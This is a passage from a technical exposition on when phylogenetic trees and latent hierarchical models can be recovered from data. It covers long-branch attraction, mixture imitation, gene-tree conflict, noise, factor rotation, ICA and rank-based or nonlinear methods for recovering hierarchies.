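Maximum likelihood avoids this error if the model allows each edge its own change probability and there are enough data. But it can make the same error if an analyst simplifies the model by giving all five edges the same change probability *p*. The three trees then assign equal probabilities to every pattern except the two-against-two ones. A split that matches the tree is more probable than one that doesn't, by *p*(1 − 2*p*)<sup>2</sup>. So for any *p*, the likelihood is highest for the tree that matches the most positions, which is the tree parsimony picks. In the example, this simplified method also converges on 13|24.

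*Molecular Phylogenetic Analyses and Real Life Data* describes simulations in which maximum likelihood outperformed other methods in most tests but missed the true tree when the assumed model was too different from the process that generated the data.

Adding parameters can bring the error back. In *Long-branch attraction in species tree estimation*, Roch, Nute and Warnow (2018) study a common analysis that fits one topology to many genes but gives each gene its own edge lengths. They prove that for genes of any fixed length, there are edge lengths for which this analysis converges on the wrong tree as the number of genes grows. This can happen even when all the genes evolved on the same tree with the same edge lengths, which is a case the fitted model allows.

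The reason is easiest to see when each gene has a single position. Maximum likelihood then fits the edge lengths to each position separately, and the best fit makes each edge either preserve the state or randomise it completely. A two-against-two pattern gets probability 1/4 if it matches the tree's split and 1/8 if it doesn't, while every other pattern gets the same probability on all three trees. The best tree is again the one whose split matches the most patterns. The number of unknowns grows with the data, so the usual guarantee for maximum likelihood doesn't apply.

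Long branches can also affect likelihood inference in finite samples, and *Utility of characters evolving at diverse rates of evolution* cites reports of this even when the model is exactly correct. Parks and Goldman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inference of Small Trees in the Presence of Long Branches*, consider the causes poorly understood, even for simple models and small trees. *Short branch attraction in phylogenomic inference under the multispecies coalescent* shows an opposite bias. When the true tree is a four-leaf star with two short edges, maximum likelihood on sequences of fixed length favours joining the two short-edged species.

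### Two sets of edge lengths can imitate another tree

Because different parts of a genome evolve in different ways, biologists use mixture models, in which each position belongs to one of several hidden classes and each class has its own edge lengths. When reconstruction methods returned wrong trees from simulated mixtures, researchers argued about which methods were flawed. Matsen and Steel (2007), in *Phylogenetic mixtures on a single tree*, showed that sometimes no method could have succeeded, because in the two-state symmetric model a mixture of two sets of edge lengths on the tree 12|34 can produce exactly the same observed distribution as a single set on the tree 13|24.

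Here is one of their examples, with edge lengths converted to correlations.

| Edge | Class one (75% of positions) | Class two (25%) | Imitated tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Leaf 2 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Leaf 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Leaf 4 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Inner edge | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| **Topology** | 12\|34 | 12\|34 | 13\|24 |

Leaf 1 has a very weak edge in class one and leaf 2 has one in class two, so these siblings are not strongly correlated in either class. Leaves 1 and 3 are fairly strongly correlated in class two, and leaves 2 and 4 have the strongest correlation in class one. An observer who can't separate the classes sees only weighted averages of the correlations. These averages give the following products for the three pairings.

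| Pairing | Class one | Class two | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 34 | 0.00048 | 0.00669 | 0.00145 |
| 13 and 24 | 0.00011 | 0.00285 | 0.00204 |
| 14 and 23 | 0.00011 | 0.00285 | 0.00145 |

Each class alone passes the product test for 12|34, but the mixture passes it for 13|24, because the product of the correlations for 13 and 24 is the largest and the other two products are equal. If the states are written as +1 and −1, the full distribution has only one free quantity besides the pairwise correlations, which is the average product of the states at all four leaves. On the tree 13|24, this average must equal the product of the correlations for 13 and 24, and in the mixture both are 0.00204. The mixture and the single tree 13|24 therefore give the same probability to every pattern of states.

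This exact agreement occurs only if one of two sibling edges is longer in class one and the other is longer in class two, while the edges of the other two leaves are both longer in the same class. The parameters must also satisfy two equations, so the mixtures that produce it form a set of measure zero, with two fewer dimensions than the space of all such mixtures.

### How far the imitated tree can be from the true one

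The same imitation can occur on larger trees, but its effect is local. *Mixed-up trees* (Matsen, Mossel and Steel, 2008) proves that if two sets of edge lengths on one tree imitate a single set on another, the two trees differ by one nearest-neighbour interchange. This change swaps two subtrees from opposite ends of an inner edge. Each of the four subtrees around that edge keeps its shape and edge lengths. In a tree with a thousand leaves, 996 of the 997 inner edges would therefore still represent correct splits.

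The proof examines five leaves at a time. There are 225 ordered pairs of five-leaf trees, which symmetry reduces to four cases. Two of these are impossible, and in the other two the trees share a split. Combining these results over all sets of five leaves shows that only one split of the whole tree can change. Conversely, any imitation on four leaves extends to a larger tree by attaching the same subtrees to both quartets.

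Differences in speed alone can't produce an imitation in this model. Suppose some positions evolve faster than others, with every edge sped up by the same factor. At any given speed on the tree 12|34, the average product of all four leaves is larger than the correlation for 13 times the correlation for 24, because only the product of correlations includes the inner edge. Both correlations fall as speed rises, so averaging over speeds can only widen the gap. The two quantities would have to be equal for the tree 13|24, so imitation is impossible. Matsen and colleagues also rule it out for two-class mixtures in which each class follows a molecular clock.

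Without a limit on the number of classes, the ambiguity becomes common. For four leaves in the two-state symmetric model, Matsen and colleagues calculate that a distribution picked uniformly at random from those that mixtures on one tree can produce has a probability of about 0.57 of being one that mixtures on another tree can produce too. Mixtures on a star, which has no inner edge, can also produce the same distribution as an ordinary tree whenever the correlation on that tree's inner edge is at least the product of the correlations on any two outer edges at opposite ends of it. If the outer edges all have correlation 0.8, the inner edge needs a correlation of at least 0.64. The constructions may need up to eight classes and extreme edge lengths, and Matsen and colleagues leave open whether such mixtures are common in real data.

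### Models that resist imitation

The two-class examples depend on having only two states. Allman, Rhodes and Sullivant (2012), in *When Do Phylogenetic Mixture Models Mimic Other Phylogenetic Models?*, prove that with four states, two or three classes on one tree can't produce the same distribution as a single process on a different tree, as long as no inner edge has length zero. The classes may differ in their mutation rates, letter frequencies and edge lengths, and the theorem has no exceptional set of parameters.

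Counting parameters shows why two states are too few. In the two-state symmetric model, a two-class mixture on four leaves has 11 parameters, but its distributions occupy only seven dimensions. For DNA, an unrestricted model on four leaves has 63 parameters, so a mixture of four classes has 4 × 63 + 3 = 255, where the extra three set the class proportions. The distributions of four DNA letters also form a 255-dimensional space, so Allman and colleagues expect imitation to become possible with four classes.

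For larger trees, comparing the number of parameters with the number of possible patterns can be falsely reassuring, because the number of patterns grows much faster. The mixture's classes may differ only around one inner edge, where the mixture has too many parameters for the four subtrees that the edge connects. Allman and colleagues call this local over-parameterisation and think it seldom matters in practice, because the evolutionary processes would have to differ in one small part of the tree and be identical everywhere else.

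Stricter models offer more protection. Under the Jukes–Cantor model, a mixture of classes on one fully branching tree cannot produce the same data as a mixture on another, however many classes each has. Allman and colleagues prove that even a mixture of classes with different fully branching trees can produce the same data as a single tree only if that tree is one of those in the mixture. An analyst who wrongly assumed a single tree would then at least recover one that is true for some positions.

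A position can also switch between being free to mutate and being fixed. Covarion models represent this with eight hidden states for DNA, an "on" and an "off" version of each letter, and only the letter is observable. *The Identifiability of Tree Topology for Phylogenetic Models* (Allman and Rhodes, 2005) proves that the topology is generically identifiable under such a model with three or more letters.

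Their proof arranges the distribution of four leaves in a 16 × 16 table, with the letters of leaves 1 and 2 indexing the rows and those of leaves 3 and 4 the columns. If the tree is 12|34, the two pairs depend on each other only through a hidden node with eight states, so the table has rank at most 8. The tables for the other two pairings typically have a higher rank. With two letters, the table is 4 × 4 and there are four hidden states, so the rank can't distinguish the pairings. Allman and Rhodes left that case open. The same argument covers mixtures of general Markov models with fewer classes than letters, so up to three classes for DNA.

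With more leaves, the number of classes can be much larger. Kagy and Sullivant prove that both the trees and their parameters are generically identifiable for mixtures of up to 2<sup>k</sup> − *k* classes with at least 2*k* + 1 leaves. With 21 leaves, this allows 1,014 classes. However, each tree must have an inner node that divides the leaves into the same three groups, at least two of which contain *k* or more leaves. An earlier theorem covered the general Markov model, but a result that holds for typical parameters can fail throughout a restricted submodel. Kagy and Sullivant therefore prove identifiability separately for Jukes–Cantor and several other common models.

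These theorems help only if the analyst fits the mixture. Matsen and Steel show that when an analyst fits a single tree to mixed data, maximum likelihood prefers the wrong topology over a region of parameter space with positive volume. If the wrong tree fits strictly better for one mixture, it also fits better for any mixture with close enough parameters. So a mixture can mislead a single-tree analysis without the coincidence in parameter values that exact imitation may require.

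### Noisy observations

Measurement noise has little effect on the topology of a latent tree if each leaf's noise depends only on that leaf. The noise acts like extra length on the edge to that leaf, so recovering the tree just takes more data. Noise does more damage when the observations include the inner nodes, as in a network of sensors.

The Chow–Liu method works well for tree models without noise, but noise can make it converge on the wrong tree. Suppose three Gaussian variables form a chain 1–2–3 with a correlation of 0.8 on each edge, so that variables 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.64. If noise in variable 2 halves its correlations with the other two to 0.4, the strongest correlation is between variables 1 and 3. The method then joins them directly, however many samples there are.

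*Robust Estimation of Tree Structured Models* (Casanellas, Garrote-López and Zwiernik, 2021) treats a tree model with noisy measurements as a latent tree. Each true variable becomes a hidden node, and its noisy measurement becomes a leaf attached to it. The usual theorems then apply, except that a leaf of the original tree now has only two neighbours, its parent and its own measurement, so its position can't be determined from the data. With arbitrary noise, a parent therefore can't be distinguished from its leaves in the original tree.

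If a parent has *k* leaves, any of these *k* + 1 variables could be the parent, and multiplying *k* + 1 over all such parents gives the number of indistinguishable trees. A chain of four or more variables has four possible arrangements, because the last two variables at each end can swap places. A star with ten variables has ten, because any of them could be the centre. The shape of the tree without its labels is always recoverable under the usual conditions on the probabilities.

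Knowing more about the noise can resolve the ambiguity. *Recoverability Landscape of Tree Structured Markov Random Fields under Symmetric Noise* (Katiyar, Basu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that noise has an unknown probability of replacing each value with one drawn uniformly at random. Its test for whether a variable could be the parent is to look for a noise level that would make the variable's neighbours independent once its true value is known. With two states, such a level exists for every leaf, so the ambiguity remains. With three or more states, the equations for the noise level can contradict one another, which rules out the candidate.

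Whether more states remove the ambiguity depends on the true distribution. If all wrong values are equally likely along an edge, as in the Jukes–Cantor model, the ambiguity remains for any number of states. When Katiyar and colleagues make one wrong value more or less likely than the others, in the same rotating pattern for every state, the whole tree becomes identifiable with four or more states, but not with three.

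### Genes whose trees differ from the species tree

Sometimes no single tree describes the data because different genes have different histories. Traced backwards in time, copies of one gene from two sister species both enter the population of the species' common ancestor, but they may not merge there. If they pass separately into an older population, one of them may merge first with a copy from a third species. Biologists call this incomplete lineage sorting. In the standard model, the multispecies coalescent, every pair of copies in the same population merges at the same rate.

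For three species, let *t* be the length of the inner edge of the species tree, measured in units of the average time a pair of gene copies takes to merge. The gene copies from the two sister species reach the older population separately with probability e<sup>−t</sup>, and each of the three pairs is then equally likely to merge first. The gene tree therefore matches the species tree with probability 1 − (2/3)e<sup>−t</sup>. For *t* = 0.1, this is 40%, against 30% for each alternative, so the most common gene tree still matches the species tree even though most genes have a different one.

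With four species, even the most common rooted gene tree can differ from the species tree. Suppose species 1 and 2 are closest, species 3 is next and species 4 is the most distant, and the inner edges are so short that all four gene copies almost always reach the oldest population separately. The first merger can join any of six pairs, the second any of three and the last only one, which gives 18 equally likely sequences. Only one sequence produces the species tree, so its probability is close to 1/18. The balanced tree that joins 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 has a probability close to 1/9, because either pair can merge first. Counting more genes would therefore increase the support for the wrong tree. Matsen and Steel cite a 2006 article by Degnan and Rosenberg on this kind of conflict between a species tree and its most likely gene tree.

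Removing the root solves the problem for four species. The split 12|34 appears in the balanced gene tree and in four unbalanced ones, whose probabilities add up to 6/18, or one third, when the inner edges have length zero. Any positive length makes this split more probable than the other two. Roch and colleagues cite a proof that the most common unrooted gene tree for four species always agrees with the species tree. Programs such as ASTRAL, which combine gene trees into a species tree, benefit from this property, but they need accurate gene trees. For genes of bounded length, Roch and colleagues prove that long branch attraction can make the wrong estimated quartet the most common.

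Many researchers instead join all the genes end to end and fit a single tree. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood then returns the tree whose distribution *q* is closest to the true distribution *p*, in the sense of having the smallest value of

$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where *i* runs over the possible patterns at the leaves. This closest tree need not be the species tree, and Roch and colleagues cite a proof that the method can converge on a wrong one. In simulations, however, it is sometimes more accurate than combining separate gene trees. Short genes give unreliable trees, and biologists can't simply use longer ones, because recombination gives different parts of a long stretch of DNA different histories.

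If the data come from just two trees, one can try to recover both. Matsen and colleagues show that under a molecular clock, the proportions of positions at which pairs of species differ determine the combined list of splits from the two trees. The list doesn't always show which splits belong to the same tree, and they give two different pairs of six-leaf trees with the same combined list. But recovering both trees for every set of six leaves is enough to reconstruct two trees of any size.

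### What can warn the analyst

The simplest check is the four-point condition, which requires the two smaller products of correlations in a quartet to be equal, apart from sampling error. A phylogenetic invariant is a more general check, a polynomial equation that holds for every distribution a given topology can produce. In the two-state symmetric model, a quartet has two invariants. One is the equality of the two smaller products, and the other is that the average product of all four leaf values equals the largest product of correlations.

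Suppose every gene's tree has outer edges of 0.8 and an inner edge of 0.5, but the topology differs between genes. The table compares pooled data from these genes with data from a single tree and data from Matsen and Steel's mixture.

| Source of the data | 12 and 34 | 13 and 24 | 14 and 23 | All four leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, 12\|34 | 0.410 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.410 |
| 70% from 12\|34, 30% from 13\|24 | 0.296 | 0.173 | 0.102 | 0.410 |
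| 40% from 12\|34, 30% from each alternative | 0.201 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.410 |
| Matsen and Steel's mixture | 0.00145 | 0.00204 | 0.00145 | 0.00204 |

The 70–30 mixture fails the four-point condition because its three products all differ. The mixture of three topologies passes because the two minority trees are equally common and their effects balance. Incomplete lineage sorting produces the same balance between the minority quartets. The three-topology mixture still fails the second invariant, because 0.410 is far from 0.201. Matsen and Steel's mixture satisfies both invariants for 13|24, so neither check can detect it.

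Invariants never hold exactly in a sample, so the analyst must judge whether sampling error could explain a deviation. Allman and colleagues note that biologists tried using linear invariants to choose trees under some models, but abandoned the method because it performed poorly, even on data without mixtures.

A wrong tree can fit the data perfectly, as in Matsen and Steel's example, whereas a wrong mutation model may at least give a poor likelihood score. The usual criteria for choosing between models, such as the Bayesian information criterion, favour the simpler of two that fit equally well, so they would select the single tree 13|24 over the mixture that produced the data. Allman and colleagues note that software will still run on a non-identifiable model and may report one answer when others fit just as well. In a Bayesian analysis, poor convergence or strong dependence on the prior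 can be a sign of non-identifiability.

Fitting a tree to each part of the data separately can reveal problems that are hidden when the data are pooled. If the two classes in Matsen and Steel's example are two genes, each gene alone gives the tree 12|34, while the combined data give 13|24. Matsen and Steel therefore suggest comparing the edge lengths of different genes before combining them, even if their topologies agree. This requires knowing which positions belong together, and it doesn't work if the classes are interleaved within a gene. Subsets can also agree on the wrong tree, because short genes may all be biased towards it.

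Another common test removes a suspected long branch and checks whether the rest of the tree changes. *Analysis of long branch extraction and long branch shortening* found this test unreliable in simulations with six species. Removing one species can leave its nearest relative on an artificially long branch, so the test can create the condition it is meant to detect.

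## Hierarchies with several parents or nonlinear mechanisms

In a latent tree, every variable below the root has exactly one parent, but many hierarchies don't have this structure. A symptom can have two causes, a document can mix several topics, and a pixel's brightness depends in a complicated way on the object, the lighting and the camera. A wider model class can describe such data, but it also contains many more hierarchies that fit the same observations, so recovering a unique hierarchy requires other restrictions.

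### Rotating the latents

Suppose four test scores depend on two independent abilities, verbal ability *V* and numerical ability *N*, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Tests 1 and 2 each have correlation 0.8 with *V*, tests 3 and 4 each have correlation 0.8 with *N*, and the rest of each score is independent noise. Tests 1 and 2 then have correlation 0.64 with each other, as do tests 3 and 4, and all other pairs are uncorrelated.

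The variables *G* = (*V* + *N*)/√2 and *D* = (*V* − *N*)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. In terms of *G* and *D*, tests 1 and 2 are 0.57*G* + 0.57*D* plus noise, and tests 3 and 4 are 0.57*G* − 0.57*D* plus noise. In this account, a general ability raises all four scores, and a second trait raises the verbal scores and lowers the numerical ones. Replacing *V* and *N* by *G* and *D* rotates the axes by 45 degrees and leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged, as would a rotation by any other angle.

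A tree rules out *G* and *D* because they give each test two parents. Once variables can have several parents, *G* and *D* can no longer be excluded this way. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain the loss of identifiability by counting. A model with *n* latents and *n* observed variables has *n*<sup>2</sup> unknown weights but only about *n*<sup>2</sup>/2 covariances, and the covariances completely determine the distribution of Gaussian data with mean zero.

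Other distributions contain more information. If *V* and *N* are coin flips worth +1 or −1, then *G* is zero whenever they differ and *D* is zero whenever they agree. Exactly one of *G* and *D* is therefore zero on each flip of the two coins, so they are dependent although uncorrelated. An analyst who requires independent latents can therefore reject *G* and *D*.

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent non-Gaussian sources from linear mixtures by finding the combinations of observed variables that are least Gaussian. This works because sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than their parts. Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the sources are identifiable up to shifts, order, scale and sign, even if the observations contain Gaussian noise. The columns of the mixing matrix must be linearly independent, and no source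 may itself be a sum of something and independent Gaussian noise.

Rotation also limits the finding that ambiguity shrinks quickly as a test gets more questions. Cui and Xu use a distance that treats rotated versions of the hidden traits as identical, so their bound doesn't show whether the traits are *V* and *N* or *G* and *D*.

### Unrestricted nonlinear mixing

Non-Gaussian latents do not make recovery unique if the observed variables can be arbitrary functions of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. Suppose the observed variables are height and weight, and for each person let *R* be the share of people of the same height who weigh less. Among people of any one height, *R* is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of height. Height and *R* together determine weight, so these two independent variables could have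 generated the data. Weight and the share of people of the same weight who are shorter could also have generated it.

The same method also gives an independent partner for any smooth combination of height and weight. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, each latent can then be stretched to have whatever distribution the analyst assumed, so such assumptions don't restore uniqueness.

The same freedom exists in the choice of latents. Two independent latents, each uniform between −1 and 1, fill a square evenly. If we rotate each point inside a circle within this square about the circle's centre, by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre, the points still fill the square evenly. The new coordinates are therefore also independent and uniform, but inside the circle each one depends on both original latents.

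Arranging the latents in a hierarchy does not by itself make the model identifiable. If every variable is an unrestricted function of its parents and some independent noise, substituting these functions into one another expresses each observed variable as a function of noise terms alone. This gives a flat model with one layer of independent latents and the same observed distribution.

Restricting the functions can help, but a useful restriction must still allow some nonlinear ones. Requiring a smooth mixing function to preserve all small distances and angles is too strict, because Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that such a function must be linear apart from a shift.

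### Stacked generative models

Machine learning researchers often fit hierarchies with variational autoencoders, which consist of a decoder network that generates data from latents and an encoder network that estimates the latents from data. In the stacked version, the decoder draws a top layer *z*<sub>L</sub>, then each lower layer given the one above it, and finally an image *x* given the bottom layer *z*<sub>1</sub>. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) argue in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* that standard training does not favor models that use their upper layers.

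Training maximises a constant minus two penalties. The first measures how far the model's distribution of images is from the true one. The second measures how far the encoder's probabilities for the latents are from the correct ones under the decoder. Neither penalty can be negative, so both are zero at the optimum, where the encoder and decoder describe the same joint distribution of images and latents.

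One can generate images by encoding an image as *z*<sub>1</sub>, decoding *z*<sub>1</sub> into a new image, and repeating. If the first image comes from the data distribution, so does the next one, because the encoder and decoder match. Zhao and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to the data distribution from any starting image if it can reach every part of that distribution. The procedure never uses layers *z*<sub>2</sub> to *z*<sub>L</sub>. They trained a three-layer model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the images from this procedure looked about as good as those from the full model.

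The proof shows that reproducing the data perfectly is no evidence of a meaningful hierarchy. It doesn't show that the upper layers have learned nothing, because the procedure uses the encoder to get the frequency of each value of *z*<sub>1</sub>, which the decoder alone would have to get from the layers above. The procedure would also work on the lowest hidden level of a latent tree, even one whose upper levels are identifiable.

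In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the random noise in one layer at a time, for digits and for photographs of house numbers. This time, nearly all the visible variation came from the top layer, and the lower two produced only minor local changes. The researchers attribute this partly to the usual choice of a Gaussian distribution for each layer given the one above. A single Gaussian can't represent the several distinct ways an object's parts vary within a category.

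Their alternative places all the latents side by side instead of in a stack. Some latents connect to the image through a shallow network and others through a deep one, on the informal assumption that more abstract features need more complex processing. In practice this produced features at different levels, but the architecture determines the order of the levels.

### Counting latents with covariances

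Much more can be recovered in linear models, even when variables have several parents. A set of latents separates two groups of observed variables if the groups are independent given those latents. In a tree, a single latent separates two groups on opposite sides of an edge, and the matrix of covariances between the groups has rank one. When variables have several parents, the rank can be higher, and it equals the number of latents needed to separate the groups.

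Take two independent latents *P* and *Q* with variance 1, and let the observed variables be the following sums, each with its own independent noise added:

- x<sub>1</sub> = *P*, x<sub>2</sub> = *Q* and x<sub>3</sub> = *P* + *Q*,
- x<sub>4</sub> = 2*P* + *Q*, x<sub>5</sub> = *P* + 3*Q* and x<sub>6</sub> = *P* − *Q*.

With x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>3</sub> in the rows and x<sub>4</sub> to x<sub>6</sub> in the columns, the covariances are

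$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & -1 \\ 3 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row is the sum of the other two, which are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. One latent could not have produced this table, and two are enough. The noise does not affect the table, because no entry is a comparison of a variable with itself.

In general, the table is a product of three matrices, which hold the weights of one group, the covariances of the *k* separating latents, and the weights of the other group. Its rank is therefore at most *k*. The rank can be lower by coincidence, for example if x<sub>4</sub>, x<sub>5</sub> and x<sub>6</sub> were each a multiple of *P* + *Q*, plus noise. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) rules out these coincidences with an assumption called rank faithfulness, which holds for all parameter values except a set of measure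 zero. The rank then equals the size of the smallest separating set, as long as both groups have more variables than that.

The method starts by looking for small groups of observed variables whose covariances with all the others have an unexpectedly low rank. If the rank is one for a pair of variables, the method gives them a single latent parent. When no such pairs remain, it looks for three variables with rank two and gives them two latent parents, and so on. To continue upwards, the method needs covariances between latents, which cannot be measured, so it uses the covariances between their observed descendants. The article proves that the ranks are the same if each set of latents separates its descendants from everything else. Later stages correct mistakes in the greedy search and refine the edges.

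A pure child of a set of latents is a variable with no parents outside the set. For a set of *k* latents that can't be split up, the article's theorem requires at least *k* + 1 pure children and another *k* + 1 neighbours. Each group needs the extra variable because a table with only *k* rows or *k* columns can't have a rank above *k*, so finding rank *k* would not be informative. Further conditions prevent sets from overlapping in confusing ways and require more neighbours for a set in the middle of a chain. A single latent needs four neighbours under this theorem, one more than in the theorems for trees.

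The result is the graph up to Markov equivalence, meaning that we can't distinguish graphs that imply the same independences from the data alone. This leaves some edge directions undetermined. But if two otherwise unrelated latents share a child, they are independent and become dependent once the child's value is given. Reversing the arrows would not reproduce this pattern, so when variables have two parents, we can identify some directions that we could not identify in a tree.

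### Choosing the sparsest weights

The rank of a covariance table gives the number of latents but not their weights. The weights of *k* latents on *n* observed variables form a matrix *A* with one column for each latent. Without the noise, the covariance matrix of the observed variables is *AHA*<sup>T</sup>, where *H* is the covariance matrix of the latents. If *H* is invertible, *AHA*<sup>T</sup> determines which vectors are weighted sums of the columns of *A*, but not which of those vectors are the columns, so the rotation problem arises again.

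Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues (2013) solve it in *Learning Topic Models and Latent Bayesian Networks Under Expansion Constraints* by choosing the vectors with the most zeros. Suppose two latents have the weights (1, 2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 2) on five variables. A weighted sum that includes both can cancel only the middle entry, so it has at least four nonzero entries. The two original weight vectors have three each, so they are the sparsest.

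More overlap removes this advantage. If the columns of weights are (1, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 1), subtracting twice the second from the first gives (1, 0, −5, −2). This vector has three nonzero entries, as both columns do, so sparsity doesn't distinguish it from a column of *A*.

The expansion condition makes sure that the columns don't overlap too much. For a set *S* of latents, let *N*(*S*) be the set of observed variables that at least one of them influences, and let *d*<sub>max</sub> be the largest number of variables that any single latent influences. The condition is

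$$|N(S)| \ge |S| + d_{\max}$$

for every set of two or more latents. The five-variable example just meets it, since 5 = 2 + 3, and the four-variable example fails. When the condition holds and the nonzero weights are typical, the columns of *A* are the sparsest vectors, up to scale. Finding them by exhaustive search is slow, but under stronger conditions on the weights an efficient optimisation method also works.

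Expansion doesn't require pure children. Anandkumar and colleagues show that large random graphs usually satisfy it if each edge's probability lies in a certain range. For 100 latents and 1,000 observed variables, that range is about 11% to 50%. At 20%, an observed variable has 20 parents on average, and variables with a single parent almost never occur.

In most linear models, each observed variable also has its own noise, which inflates its variance. To remove this noise, Anandkumar and colleagues require three separate groups of observed variables, each of which would determine the latents if there were no noise, so there must be at least three times as many observed variables as latents. The method then gives *A* and the covariances of the latents. These covariances can be used as the data for the next layer up, so repeating the method can recover a hierarchy in which each layer is at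 most a third as large as the one below. The theorem therefore covers a full tree in which every inner node has three children, but not one in which every inner node has two, whereas the theorems for trees cover both.

Covariances still don't show which latent influences which within a layer. If the latents depend on one another linearly and their noise is non-Gaussian, Anandkumar and colleagues can recover these influences too, using third-order averages and ICA.

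### Layers of binary latents

The available theorems also require each discrete layer to be smaller than the one below it. A deep discrete encoder has several layers of two-state latents, and each variable can depend on several variables in the layer above. Pure children make such a model identifiable, which can be proved by applying Kruskal's theorem to one layer at a time.

Suppose the graph is known, a layer has *K* latents, and all 2<sup>K</sup> combinations of their states are possible. We can combine one pure child of each latent into a single observed variable. If each child's distribution depends on its parent, this group has Kruskal rank 2<sup>K</sup>, the maximum. A second pure child of each latent gives another such group. The remaining variables form a third group, which needs a Kruskal rank of only 2, meaning that no two combinations give it the same distribution. The ranks then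 add up to 2 × 2<sup>K</sup> + 2, the minimum the theorem requires for 2<sup>K</sup> hidden states.

The theorem then gives the probability of every combination and the distribution of each variable given each combination. A pure child's distribution depends only on its parent's state, so we can identify that state in each combination, up to swapping the names of the two states. The probabilities of the combinations are also the joint distribution of the layer, so they can be used as the observed distribution for the layer above.

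Each step needs at least 2*K* + 1 variables to recover *K* latents, so every layer is less than half the size of the one below it. Starting from 127 observed variables, the latent layers could have 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 variables. A larger layer might still be identifiable in some other way. Even where the proof applies, nobody could carry out its steps directly on data, because 63 latents have about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> combinations, so one has to fit a compact model instead of estimating each probability separately.

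### Climbing a nonlinear hierarchy

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, prove a uniqueness theorem for continuous hierarchies with nonlinear mechanisms. Each variable can be a vector of several numbers and is a function of its parents and independent noise. The graph must satisfy two conditions:

- Every latent has at least two pure children.
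- No directed path connects two variables that share a parent.

The mechanisms must satisfy stronger conditions. They must be differentiable, and every latent and noise term must be a differentiable function of all the observed variables together, so that the observed variables retain all the information in the latents and noise terms. Each latent's influence must also vary enough over its range, which excludes purely linear mechanisms, and every coordinate of a latent must affect each of its children.

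The proof starts with just two observed vectors, which share a latent *z*:

$$v_1 = g_1(z, s_1), \qquad v_2 = g_2(z, s_2).$$

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> is noise that affects only *v*<sub>1</sub>, while *s*<sub>2</sub> affects only *v*<sub>2</sub> and may depend on *z*. Under the conditions above, any model of this form that reproduces the joint distribution of *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> recovers *z* up to a one-to-one map, so its estimate contains all the information in *z* and nothing from *s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>2</sub>. Earlier theorems required *z* to be computable from either vector alone, but here it only needs to be computable from both together.

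Kong and colleagues then apply this result one level at a time. In one of their examples, latents *a* and *b* each have three observed children and share a latent child *c*, which has three observed children of its own.

1. Compare each observed variable with all the others. What it shares with them is the information in its parents, so this gives an estimate of *a*, *b* or *c*.
2. Merge the duplicates. Two variables with the same parent give estimates that predict each other perfectly.
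3. Replace the three children of *c* by *c* itself. The children of *a* and *b* must stay for now, because *a* and *b* are parents of *c*, and the theorem doesn't allow a parent and its child in the same comparison.
4. Repeat the comparison with *c* among the variables. What *c* shares with the others is the information in *a* and *b* combined. This estimate predicts both *a* and *b*, but neither predicts it, so the method recognises it as a combination and splits it.
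5. Now that all the children of *a* and *b* are in the comparison, replace them by *a* and *b*, and continue upwards.

In a simulation with a shared child of this kind, the combined estimate explained 86% to 90% of the variation in the estimates from the other variables. The figure was only 52% to 55% in the opposite direction.

Each latent can be recovered only up to a one-to-one map. A temperature, for example, could be recovered as its cube. If a single latent vector contains an object's size and colour, the estimate could be two numbers that each mix size and colour. The theorem shows that the latents can be separated from each other, but it doesn't determine the scale or axes within each one. Kong and colleagues note that recovering the separate coordinates requires further assumptions, such as data from several distributions.

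They also prove that the graph is identifiable, including the direction of every edge. Edge directions in an unrestricted latent tree cannot be determined from any data, so identifying them here relies on the stronger assumptions about the mechanisms.

The assumption that no information is lost is the most restrictive. Even a single Gaussian latent with three noisy leaves violates it, because the latent's value remains uncertain even when the leaves and all the correlations are known. The three observed numbers can't smoothly encode both the latent and three noise terms. The assumption is more plausible for images, where one observed variable may be a vector of many numbers that repeat much of the same information.

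Kong and colleagues tested their method on images with a known hierarchy. They made two random crops of each MNIST digit and randomly rotated each crop twice, which gave four views. Estimates from two views of the same crop explained 65% to 78% of each other's variation, compared with 42% to 53% for views of different crops, so the method grouped the views correctly. They also tested it on about 19,500 responses to 30 questions from an online personality test. The lowest latents grouped questions about the same trait, as the test's designers intended, but some questions didn't fit into any group.

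### Rank tests for nonlinear models

Two later methods try to count the latents in nonlinear models without assuming that their values can be computed exactly. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2024) takes the average of one group of observed variables, *y*, for each value of another group, *x*. It then uses the Jacobian of this average, which is the table of its derivatives with respect to the entries of *x*. The method assumes that some summary of *x*, with only as many numbers as there are latents, contains all the information *x* has about those latents.

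If *k* latents separate the groups, the average of *y* depends on *x* only through *k* numbers. By the chain rule, the Jacobian then has rank at most *k*. Except in cases of probability zero, the rank equals the size of the smallest separating set, as with covariances in the linear case. Prashant and colleagues also require every latent to have two pure children and the graph to have strict layers, meaning that all observed descendants of a latent are the same number of steps below it. They recover the whole graph up to the names of the latents, but not the latents' values.

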